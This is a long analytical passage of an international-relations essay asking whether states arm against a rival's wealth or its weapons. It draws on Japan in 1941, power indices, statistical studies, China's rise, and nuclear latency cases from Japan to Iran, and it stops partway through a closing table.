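Japanese leaders had known for decades that the United States could outproduce them. In July 1940, a month after the fall of France, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships. GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, which reproduces a US Navy report, puts the expansion at about 70 per cent. The stated motive was largely the danger in the Atlantic, where the British fleet might disappear if Germany conquered Britain, leaving the United States in need of a navy for each ocean. A year and a half after the act passed, 343 American warships were in service and another 344 were under construction.

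Japanese naval doctrine held that Japan could win a Pacific war only if its fleet was at least 70 per cent as large as the American one. According to *Admiral Nagano Osami and the Japanese Navy's Decision for War* (2025), Japanese intelligence indicated in the spring of 1941 that the navy had reached this ratio against the US Pacific Fleet, but the American shipbuilding programme made it practically impossible to maintain. The forecasts appear in ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a monograph that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war.

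| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships building or planned, end of 1941 | under 320,000 tons | over 1,900,000 tons |
| Most that Japan thought it could build in a year | 300,000 tons | five to six times as much |
| Japanese fleet as a share of the American, 1941 | 70 to 75 per cent | |
| Same, forecast for 1943 | about 50 per cent | |
| Same, forecast for 1944 | 30 per cent or less | |

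At its greatest possible rate, Japan would have needed more than six years to match what the Americans already had on order. According to the monograph, Japan expected the United States to produce 47,900 aircraft in 1942 and 85,000 in 1943, and both figures are within 1 per cent of what American factories later delivered. Intelligence forecasts are not usually that accurate, so the monograph may fill gaps with figures learned after the war, and its figures need some caution.

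Statements by Japanese leaders in 1941 show the same fear of rivals' growing strength. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano warned on 6 September that American preparations would be so advanced by the second half of 1942 that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them. At another conference on 5 November, the army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, gave the arms race, especially in aircraft, as his first reason for not delaying. He also said that since the war in Europe began, the garrison in Malaya had grown about eightfold and the one in the Philippines about fourfold. The region's armies totalled a little more than 200,000 men, and he expected them to grow faster.

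#### Idle industry, ships on order and oil

Japan faced three American advantages at once, and they gave it conflicting reasons for and against war. Taken alone, America's overall industrial potential made it sensible for Japan to avoid war. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, that as late as 1940 the Japanese staffs had no plan to fight a coalition of Western powers, because they were realistic about Japan's economic weakness. In September 1941 Nagano still said that Japan had no means of subduing the United States, and that even victory in a decisive sea battle would not end the war.

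The warships on order gave Japan a reason to fight early if it was going to fight at all. A battleship or an aircraft carrier took more than three years to build, so most of the large ships that could join the American fleet by 1943 had to be under construction already. The forecast fall from over 70 per cent to about 50 therefore mainly reflected potential that was already being converted into ships. The further fall to 30 per cent depended more on what American yards would build once they were working at full capacity.

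But the Two-Ocean Navy Act did not by itself produce a decision for war. ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another monograph in the same series, reports that eight months after the act passed, the Japanese naval staff had only "an extremely rough study" of total war against the United States and Britain. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, did have his staff working on an attack on Pearl Harbor by January 1941, and the army was training troops for the tropics. Most of the preparations were for seizing European colonies in south-east Asia, which Germany's victories had left exposed.

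The oil embargo limited how long Japan could wait before going to war. In late July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, partly to press the Dutch East Indies for oil. On 26 July the United States froze Japanese assets, and Britain and the Dutch did the same, which in effect cut Japan off from most of its oil. According to the monograph, the freeze came as a complete surprise and "virtually forced" Japan to study plans for war. Nagano told the Emperor that the navy had enough oil for a year and a half of fighting. The head of the planning board thought the blockade would bring Japan down within two years.

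The sources disagree about Nagano's views in 1941. *Admiral Nagano Osami* describes him as a leading advocate of war from soon after his appointment in April, which would mean that the shipbuilding forecasts had persuaded him before the embargo. Morton writes that after the embargo he advised the Emperor to abandon the alliance with Germany and come to terms with Washington. Either way, he had not won the government over before July. By 6 September it had agreed to prepare for war and to set a deadline for diplomacy to succeed.

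Without the embargo, Japan would probably not have attacked in December 1941, though it might have done so later. Without the American building programme, the embargo would still have pushed Japan towards the oil of the Indies, but negotiating through the winter would have been safer. Japan would have lost oil by waiting, but it would not also have faced a much larger American fleet. The two pressures made each other worse. Some American officers wanted a delay for the same reason Japan feared one, which was that it would give the United States time to strengthen its forces. In November, Brigadier General Leonard Gerow of the army's war plans division supported a temporary agreement because it would let the United States complete its defences in the Philippines.

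Japan could also have given up its war in China, as the United States insisted. On 14 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, told his war minister, Hideki Tojo, that Japan "ought to give in for a time" to avoid a war. Tojo refused, and within days he had replaced Konoye. The argument in Tokyo that October was about China, and an army that had fought there for four years might have refused to leave even if the American navy had not been growing. That makes it less clear that a commitment problem explains the refusal, although a Japan that made concessions would have faced an American fleet three times the size of its own by 1944, with nothing to prevent further demands.

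### Conversion, time and trust

Britain in 1921 and Japan in 1941 are the most useful cases to compare, because both were reacting to American shipbuilding. Britain accepted naval equality with the United States, while Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In both cases Congress had already voted for the ships and the yards had begun work. This conversion of potential into warships helps explain why both countries reacted, but it cannot explain why their reactions differed.

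| Rival's capacity | Conversion when the reaction came | Time left to respond | Relations | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1914 | Begun, due by 1917 | About three years, but German plans needed a slow Russia | Hostile alliances | Took the risk of war |
| United States, 1921 | Half-built ships | Several years, but little money | Friendly | Conceded parity by treaty |
| Germany, 1920s | Small and mostly secret | Many years | Hostile, with treaty limits | Allies, forts and a legal campaign |
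| United States, 1941 | Largest naval programme ever | One to two years, with oil running out | Close to war | Attacked |

Time to respond helps a state only if it can use that time. France had a decade and most of its capacity was unused, so it could wait and still build later, although it started too late. Japan had almost no unused capacity left to convert. Its army had grown from 20 divisions to 50 between 1936 and 1941, and Morton says that by the end of 1941 the country was so fully mobilised that it scarcely noticed the transition to total war. Another two years would have added little to what Japan could build and a great deal to what the United States could. Germany in 1914 was between these two cases, because it still had untrained men and unspent money, but more divisions would not have fixed its war plan's dependence on slow Russian mobilisation.

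Political relations mattered partly because they determined what the weaker side would lose by conceding. Britain gave up its naval lead to a country that made no claim on its territory, whereas Japan would have had to give up a war of conquest to a country that opposed its whole policy in Asia and had just cut off its fuel. Relations also affected what the stronger side would offer. Hughes proposed to scrap more tonnage than he asked any other country to scrap. The United States made Japan no comparable offer in 1941, when American shipyards were also building warships for use against Germany. It could hardly have stopped building them to reassure Japan without leaving itself exposed in the Atlantic.

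## Do states arm against wealth or against weapons?

Britain in 1921 and Japan in 1941 each faced a rich rival that was already building ships, so neither case shows how they would have reacted to the rival's wealth alone. Data on many countries over many years could in principle separate the effect of wealth from the effect of weapons, but only if the two are measured separately. The most widely used index of national power combines them.

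### Measuring what a state could build

That index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic collection of data on states and wars. It averages a country's share of the world total on six indicators: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The first two measure fielded forces and the other four measure potential. A country with no armed forces, but with 18 per cent of the world's people, city-dwellers, steel and energy, would score 12 per cent. A country with 30 per cent of the world's soldiers and military spending, and 3 per cent of each of the other four indicators, would also score 12 per cent. If states react to a rival's CINC score, the score alone cannot show whether they are reacting to its forces or its potential.

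CINC also doesn't measure how advanced an economy is. The political scientist Jennifer Lind points out in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that the index placed the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1970s, when the Soviet economy was falling behind technologically. In 2007 it ranked India third in the world, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, doesn't count soldiers, but it can make a poor country look strong merely because many people live there. Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Doubling the population at the same income per head doubles the score, while doubling everyone's income quadruples it. *Bread before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Fariss and Markowitz 2020) instead subtracts the cost of keeping the population alive from GDP. The remainder,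 called surplus domestic product, is what a government could in theory spend on guns or anything else.

Beckley uses China and Britain in the nineteenth century to show how gross size misleads. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated China's GDP in 1870 at about $190 billion in 1990 prices, and Britain's at $100 billion. But income per head was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. The table applies all three measures to Maddison's estimates, assuming for the last row that subsistence cost $400 a head.

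| China's strength as a multiple of Britain's | 1820 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Surplus domestic product | 2.7 | 0.5 |

By 1870 China had lost two wars to Britain, the second of which ended with British and French troops in Beijing. GDP for 1870 still puts China ahead of Britain, while the other two measures correctly put Britain ahead. But for 1820 all three put China well ahead, and the first war began only nineteen years later. China's government collected little tax for the size of its economy, and its war junks were far inferior to British steamers. Beckley's measure reduces the error in GDP, but not enough to explain China's defeat in that first war, because it does not measure how much of a surplus the state can collect or what its engineers know how to build.

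Income per head can also make a country look weaker than it is. Soviet income per head never rose above 37 per cent of the American level, but Moscow held down consumption and put the savings into rockets and bombs. China's national average today is much lower than the average for the roughly 50 million people of Beijing and Shanghai. A state can build advanced weapons if some of its regions and industries are advanced.

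Lind asks how much power a great power needs. She took the countries that historians generally count as great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compared each with the leading state of its day. The median great power had 27 per cent of the leader's GDP and 15 per cent of its score on Beckley's measure, but 48 per cent of its military spending. Great powers evidently converted more of their potential into military spending than the leader did. This is to be expected, because scholars drew up the list partly by looking at armies.

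The comparison is more useful for finding countries that were rich but lightly armed. In 1980 Japan scored 32 per cent of the American level on Beckley's measure, twice the median for a great power, while its military spending was 6 per cent of America's. If states fear capacity itself, Japan should have alarmed other states. Americans did worry about Japanese industry, and in 1987 the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over semiconductors. But over the same years it was pressing Japan to spend more on its armed forces. The United States could treat Japan's wealth as both a commercial threat and a military asset because Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil. It might have reacted very differently to a hostile Japan with the same factories.

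### What the statistical studies can separate

A clean test would compare how states respond to two rivals that are equally hostile and equally well armed, but one of which is much richer. Such pairs are rare because rich states tend to have larger forces and hostile states tend to arm.

*The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) tests whether the risk of conflict predicts military spending, using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. It first estimates each country's risk of entering a fatal military dispute from such factors as distance, relative power, trade and political regimes. Each additional percentage point of risk went with about 3 per cent more spending, so a country that spent $10 billion and saw its risk rise from 2 to 5 per cent would be expected to spend about $900 million more. The estimate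 accounts separately for arms races, so it does not just reflect countries' reactions to their rivals' military budgets.

This supports the realists who think states weigh probabilities rather than prepare for the worst case. It does not settle whether states arm against wealth, because a neighbour's growing power, a collapse in trade and a coup across the border can each raise the estimated risk, and the 3 per cent is an average response to all of them.

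Wealth has a larger role in *Power, proximity, and democracy* (Markowitz and Fariss 2018), which examines why only some powerful states acquire forces that can fight far from home. Its measure of competition combines other states' economic resources with their distance and the compatibility of their political interests. States that faced more competition by this measure invested more in such forces. On this evidence, arming is associated with the wealth of nearby states that have conflicting interests. But a rich, hostile neighbour usually has a large army as well, and the measure does not show how much of the reaction the army alone would have caused.

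Statistical models of how military spending spreads between countries come closer to comparing wealth with weapons directly. In these models, the share of GDP a country spends on its forces depends mainly on what other countries spend on theirs, and those countries' GDP matters in only a limited number of cases. This is the best statistical evidence that states arm mostly against weapons. Its main weakness is that the models link countries largely by shared borders, so a rich ally next door counts the same as a rich enemy. No published study appears to vary a rival's unused capacity while holding its forces and hostility constant.

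Studies of coalitions and arms build-ups mostly compare one state's forces with another's. Jack Levy and William Thompson, whose work underlies Fiammenghi's one-third threshold, measured land powers by their armies and sea powers by their warships. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they found that over about five centuries coalitions often formed against the leading land power in Europe. At sea, greater dominance brought fewer and smaller coalitions, and states allied with the leading naval power more often than against it. Fielded forces in general therefore do not seem to provoke balancing; an army that can occupy a neighbour does so far more reliably than a fleet that protects trade.

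In *Balancing in Neorealism* (2015), Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato found that great powers since 1816 routinely kept up with the forces of their main competitors and soon copied important military innovations, but seldom made firm alliances in peacetime. They studied states that already saw each other as competitors, so their findings cannot show whether a country's wealth would have alarmed states that had no quarrel with it. But if great powers usually catch up with a rival's new weapons, they have less need to arm before those weapons exist.

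Domestic politics also affects how strongly a state reacts. According to von Hagen-Jamar (2017), democracies spent on their armed forces in proportion to the foreign threat they faced between the French Revolution and the First World War, and autocracies responded less. He attributes this to elected leaders' need to provide a broad public with benefits, including national security. An autocrat may also want an army to use against his own subjects, so some of the arming that looks like a response to a rich neighbour may be unrelated to that neighbour.

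### Why so few states balanced against the United States after 1991

After the Soviet collapse, the United States had both the world's largest economy and by far its strongest armed forces. States that arm against either wealth or weapons should therefore have armed against it, but most did not. One explanation is distance, since the United States is a sea power with an ocean on either side. Levy and Thompson's results suggest that other states would find its strength less threatening than that of a large army next door. But American troops were already stationed in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which removed much of the distance for those countries' neighbours. Distance also does not explain why some states reacted and others about as far away did not.

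American intentions explain these differences better. Allies that expected Washington to protect them cut their forces in the 1990s, while China, which had reason to expect a fight with the United States over Taiwan, began a major military modernisation. Even allies resisted when they disliked what the United States was doing. In 2003 France and Germany joined Russia in opposing the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. Some scholars call this soft balancing, the use of diplomacy and institutions to obstruct a stronger state. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied that ordinary policy disagreements explain such episodes just as well. France and Germany opposed a particular war and did not build up their armies against the United States.

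A third explanation is the size of the American lead. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a lead so large and obvious would discourage anyone from challenging it. China's behaviour supports a weaker version of this argument, since the lead seems to have affected how China armed more than whether it did. Oriana Skylar Mastro, whom Lind cites, argues that China developed weapons to exploit American weaknesses rather than trying to copy American military power, partly because copying it risked a hostile reaction from Washington and partly because China's own goals were mostly regional.

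China's modernisation is also the clearest case of a state reacting to weapons rather than wealth. By the 1990s the United States had been the world's richest country for about a century, so its wealth was nothing new. But in that decade American precision weapons destroyed much of an Iraqi army whose equipment resembled China's, and in 1996 Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis. American forces and their use gave Beijing a reason to modernise, and Chinese economic growth paid for it.

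Fiammenghi notes that whether this counts as balancing depends on whether the term requires most states to take part or only requires a balance to form. Realism is also hard to disprove here, because one branch can explain states balancing and another can explain them accepting a dominant power. On the narrower question of latent potential, the years after 1991 mainly show that states that felt safe with the United States were not alarmed even by its combination of enormous wealth and fielded forces.

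### China's growth and the reaction to it

China is a better test, because its economy grew for decades before its forces could threaten much beyond its coast. Output rose by about 10 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018. If other states arm against capacity itself, they should have begun arming against China in the 1990s or soon after.

On the whole, the United States, Japan and Taiwan did not act against China's latent military potential, even in the years when it was growing fastest. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, although Mearsheimer argued that same year that it had a strong interest in slowing Chinese growth. Japan's defence budget fell slightly for about a decade until 2012. Even Taiwan, the most exposed, let its military spending fall by roughly half as a share of GDP between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. Part of that fall reflects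 Taiwan's own economic growth, and both Japan and Taiwan could hope for American help.

The reaction came later, often after Chinese actions. Japan's defence budget began to rise in 2013, after a confrontation over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Philippines agreed in 2014 to let American forces use some of its bases, two years after losing control of Scarborough Shoal to Chinese ships. The United States announced in 2011 that it would shift military attention to Asia, and its 2018 defence strategy put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. By then China had stealth fighters, aircraft carriers and many accurate missiles that could hit targets throughout Asia.

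Lind argues that relations between Washington and Beijing worsened because the balance of power changed. She finds that by 2023 China had 130 per cent of American GDP, adjusted for lower Chinese prices, and 36 per cent of the American score on Beckley's measure. Its military spending was 32 per cent of America's, within the normal range for a great power. But China's economy, forces and assertiveness had all grown by the 2010s, so we cannot tell from timing alone which mattered most to Washington.

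China's neighbours all faced the same Chinese economy but responded differently. Japan and the Philippines, which had active territorial disputes with China, moved closer to the United States, while Cambodia accepted Chinese help in expanding a naval base. Philippine policy also shifted over time. President Rodrigo Duterte courted Beijing after 2016, and his successor gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023. The Chinese economy was larger by then, but the change had more to do with politics in Manila and with Chinese ships harassing Philippine ones. China's wealth is therefore a poor guide to which of its neighbours would react, or when.

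Recent budgets continue the later pattern. Japan reached its military spending target of 2 per cent of GDP in the 2025 fiscal year, two years early, although Lind wrote in 2024 that Germany had walked back its plans for higher military spending and that Japan might do the same. Japan spent around 11 trillion yen, or about $70 billion. Lind's normal range for great powers begins at a quarter of American military spending, and Japan is still well below that. Taiwan's government proposed spending about 3.3 per cent of GDP in 2026, though it counted spending more broadly than in the past. China announced increases of about 7 per cent for both 2025 and 2026.

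Most of China's military potential is still unused. Lind cites estimates that China spends 1.7 to 2 per cent of GDP on its armed forces, while the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 per cent. If China doubled its share and the United States did not respond, Chinese spending would rise from 32 to 64 per cent of the American level. These figures probably understate how much of its potential China already uses, because soldiers cost less there and the official budget leaves out the coast guard. Adjusting for Chinese prices would add well over $100 billion to Chinese spending. Yet American military spending fell from nearly 5 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 3.4 per cent in 2023, largely because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. This decline is hard to explain if the United States was arming against everything China could build.

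A defender of the balancing argument could answer that governments feared China's growth all along but could not get voters to pay for a response until Chinese ships appeared. This is probably partly true. Lind notes that the Japanese public opposes higher taxes for defence, and a government can justify such taxes more easily by pointing to an incident at sea than to a growth rate. Growth also makes each incident more worrying. A Chinese patrol near the Senkakus would matter less to Tokyo if China could not afford to send ten more. On this view, China's neighbours reacted when they did because of its conduct, but its potential helped determine how strongly they reacted.

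The United States has also acted against Chinese capacity more directly, with tariffs from 2018 and limits on exports of advanced chips from 2022. It had used tariffs against Japan in the 1980s, but the chip controls were openly meant to keep China from using the chips to modernise its forces. Although Lind thinks China is adapting to them successfully, the controls are still a reaction to what China could build, and one that does not appear in military budgets.

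## Nuclear latency: what happens when a state could build the bomb

Nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them, is a better test of how states react to unused capacity than steel output or GDP. A rich economy can support almost any weapon, so it is hard to tell which part of it a rival fears. The capacity to build nuclear weapons depends on a few kinds of plant, inspectors can often measure what those plants produce, and having them is clearly different from having a bomb. Latency is also fairly common. In *Influence Without Arms*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries that have developed the most sensitive nuclear technology since the 1940s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

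### From reactor fuel to a bomb

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the spent fuel for use in reactors or weapons. A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad and never reprocesses it has no easy source of material for a bomb.

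A state must obtain fissile material, build it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a missile or aircraft. Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* calls the first step by far the hardest. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and only seven have succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to open a first demonstration plant and fifteen to open a large one. A state that already has such a plant could be more than a decade ahead of one starting from nothing, although a rich country in a hurry can move faster. The United States had made little progress toward a bomb when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor but had one less than four years later.

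Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It is shorter than conversion time because it leaves out building the weapon, which might take several months to more than a year. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep its breakout time at a year or more. By 2024, after the agreement had broken down, the American secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

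Breakout time can fall this far because most of the work of enrichment is done early. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, the limit in the 2015 agreement, there are about 26, so more than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. At 60 per cent, the level Iran later reached, over 99 per cent have been removed. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at this level, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten.

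### Leverage without a bomb

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country had a powerful research and industrial base and would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann thinks a threat like this can deter an attack in three ways. The attacker may not want to live beside a nuclear-armed enemy after the war, it may fear that the victim will finish a bomb during the war and use it, or it may suspect that the victim already has one. In 1991 Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general commanding the coalition against Iraq, worried that Iraq had a bomb. Iraq did not have one, though Saddam Hussein had ordered a crash programme to build one by that April. Schwarzkopf's worry did not prevent the ground war, which was over by the end of February.

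The main weakness of latency as a deterrent is that an attacker can hope to win, or to destroy the plants, before the bomb is ready, as Iraq's defeat illustrates. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace but that the mere ability to build them would not.

Latency may be more useful in bargaining. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state trying to win concessions from Washington can have too much latency as well as too little. Suppose the United States would count another nuclear-armed state as a loss of 10. A deal that lowers a beginner's chance of building a bomb from 10 per cent to zero is worth 1 to the Americans. A deal that lowers a more capable state's chance from 50 per cent to 10 per cent is worth 4. If a state is so close that it would probably build the bomb even with a deal, and the deal lowers its chance only from 90 per cent to 80 per cent, the deal is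 again worth 1.

North Korea's experience fits this pattern. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed. In the early 2000s North Korean officials handed a visiting American scientist a jar of plutonium and told his group that they had seen the country's deterrent. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Volpe examines why some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build the bomb, while many others tried and failed.

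Fuhrmann is more optimistic than Volpe about states that can already make the material for a bomb. He thinks they can still reassure others by keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and by not working on explosives or preparing a test site. Volpe thinks that by then a state would have to give up too much to make its promise convincing. Japan fits Fuhrmann's view well, while Iran, at least since 2021, fits Volpe's better.

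### Why the statistical studies disagree

An early dataset that Fuhrmann helped compile lists 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. They belonged to 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. The compilers used it to study militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1945 to 2000, ranging from threats of force to war. They found that a state with latency was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute than an otherwise similar state without it. They called this evidence preliminary, partly because they had counted a country with one small laboratory plant as latent in the same way as Japan.

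In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached almost the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant evidence that latent states were targeted less often in violent disputes. They also found that latent states were more likely to face US sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Their finding on violent disputes and the opposing one could both be right if latency discourages threats but not fighting. However, a later analysis of all kinds of disputes up to 2004 also found no effect on being targeted, so the choice of disputes cannot fully explain the disagreement.

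Fuhrmann's newer research suggests that the earlier studies averaged together two kinds of state, those racing to build a bomb and those content to keep the option. He measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them became latent. He then subtracted the change among comparable pairs in which neither did, and attributed the remainder to latency. When the newly latent state was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar by this measure, and this lasted for at least six years. When it was racing, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

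Fuhrmann finds the same split in outcomes that matter more than UN votes, which are a weak measure of influence because governments risk little by casting them. Latent states that showed restraint faced fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Latent states that raced for a bomb faced more preventive attacks and set off arms races. A racing state has already begun to convert its capacity, so these results support the view that rivals fear conversion more than capacity itself.

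Fuhrmann's findings are less convincing because states do not race at random. A state is more likely to race when its relations with a rival are getting worse, and those relations might have kept worsening without any nuclear programme. His method controls for lasting differences between pairs of states, but it cannot fully control for a quarrel that was already growing.

The same problem can bias the simpler comparisons in either direction. Suppose latency has no effect, and that each year 10 per cent of states with a hostile rival face a dispute, compared with 1 per cent of other states. Take 100 states of each kind. If 30 of the threatened states and 10 of the others acquire latency, nearly 8 per cent of latent states will face a dispute each year, compared with 5 per cent of the rest, and latency will look dangerous. If mostly safe, rich countries build the plants, so that 5 threatened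 states and 45 others acquire latency, the figures will be about 2 and 7 per cent, and latency will look like an excellent deterrent. Real latent states include both kinds, with North Korea among the threatened and the Netherlands among the safe.

Counting only countries with working enrichment or reprocessing plants also leaves out states attacked by rivals before they had one. Syria, whose reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, is not among the 31 countries in the early dataset.

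Fuhrmann's comparison of Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s comes closer to isolating what alarms other governments. He thinks the two could have built a bomb in roughly the same time, but Argentina was developing enrichment, while Belgium's reprocessing plant had closed in 1974. Other governments worried about an Argentine bomb, but he found no sign that they worried about a Belgian one. In 1958, when Belgium was planning its plant, the CIA had considered whether the country might want nuclear weapons. Belgium, unlike Argentina, was also a NATO member under American protection, so its inactivity may not have been the only reason other governments were unconcerned.

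### Japan and South Korea

Japan has far more bomb material than Iran ever had. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with nearly 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, although plutonium from power reactors is harder to make into a reliable weapon. Japan also has a uranium enrichment plant. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build a bomb within a year, and other estimates have ranged from under six months to two years.

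Japan's neighbours have mostly responded with complaints. China has criticised Japan's plutonium stockpile at the United Nations, but it tested its own bomb in 1964, thirteen years before Japan opened its first reprocessing plant. North Korea's leaders were mainly worried about the United States. There is no good evidence that either country built nuclear weapons because of Japan's capacity, and neither has attacked Japan's plants. China is more alarmed by talk of Japan building weapons than by the stockpile itself. In December 2025, after an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, Beijing called the matter serious, though the stockpile had hardly changed in years.

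Some Japanese leaders think their country's ability to build nuclear weapons protects it. One former defence minister called this ability a tacit nuclear deterrent. They may be right, but American forces and nuclear weapons also protect Japan, and nobody has shown that China or North Korea held back because of what Japan could build.

South Korea has had less freedom than Japan. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, officially for civilian use. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wrote that Seoul had to understand that its whole security relationship with the United States was at stake, and South Korea gave up the plant. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77 per cent. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council.

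American policy has since softened. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea and approved of the country building nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea still needs American consent to enrich uranium, and it has no enrichment plant. Its government says it wants a secure supply of fuel, and South Korean politicians have long complained that the United States allows Japan what it denies them. North Korea warned that the submarines would lead others in the region to seek nuclear weapons.

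### Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Iraq belonged to the NPT and IAEA inspectors visited the site, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built three to five bombs of the kind dropped on Hiroshima. Israel struck before the reactor was fuelled, when an attack would not spread radioactive material. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme that included enrichment. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam try harder to get one.

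In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria. Syria, which had built the reactor with North Korean help and never declared it to the IAEA, did not retaliate. According to Fuhrmann, Israeli officials were confident that this one site was Syria's entire capacity to make a bomb.

Both raids came early, when a few aircraft could destroy a programme with little harm to the attacker. Fuhrmann argues that enrichment plants make such attacks less attractive, because a country that can run them usually has many sites, can move centrifuges or put them underground, and keeps its knowledge after an attack. He wrote in 2024 that once the plants are working, it may be too late to destroy them without unacceptable consequences.

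### Iran since June 2025

A year later, Israel and the United States bombed working plants in Iran. Israel began on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined nine days later, hitting sites including Fordow, about 300 feet under a mountain. In March, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said it had newer evidence that Iran was working towards one.

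Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent since 2021, so capacity alone does not explain why the attack came in 2025. By then its stockpile had grown, and talks with Washington had not produced a deal. An attack would have been very risky in 2021, but it was much less so by 2025. During 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to deter Israel, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

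The strikes damaged the plants but also ended most outside knowledge of what remained. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes. Iran then stopped admitting them to the bombed sites, and in October 2025 it declared the 2015 agreement over. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal inspections were legally untenable because of threats and acts of aggression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Talks in Geneva ended on 26 February without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel began a second war, which President Trump said was meant to keep Iran from building a bomb.

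The nuclear dispute continued after the heaviest fighting ended in April. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and on 13 November the agency reported that it still could not verify where the uranium was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the missing uranium at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent and almost 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that most people believed the more enriched material was still near Isfahan. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026), Iran refuses to send any enriched uranium abroad and says it needs the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

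Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan in June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Murphy and Götz (2026), in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*, report that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

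Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. Iran might need only weeks if it can reach its uranium and has working centrifuges, but far longer if the uranium is buried under rubble. The attacks probably lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also made it less likely that others would detect the work in time. As in the model of preventive attack, poor information gives rivals a reason to strike on suspicion. Iran also benefits somewhat from the uncertainty, though its latency had already failed to prevent two wars.

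### What separates tolerated from attacked latency

| State | Capacity at the time | Inspections | Relations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Plutonium for about a thousand bombs | Yes | American ally | Complaints |
| South Korea, 2025 | Small past experiments, no plant | Yes | American ally | American support for enrichment |
| Iraq, 1981 | Unfuelled reactor | Yes | Enemy of Israel | Israeli attack |
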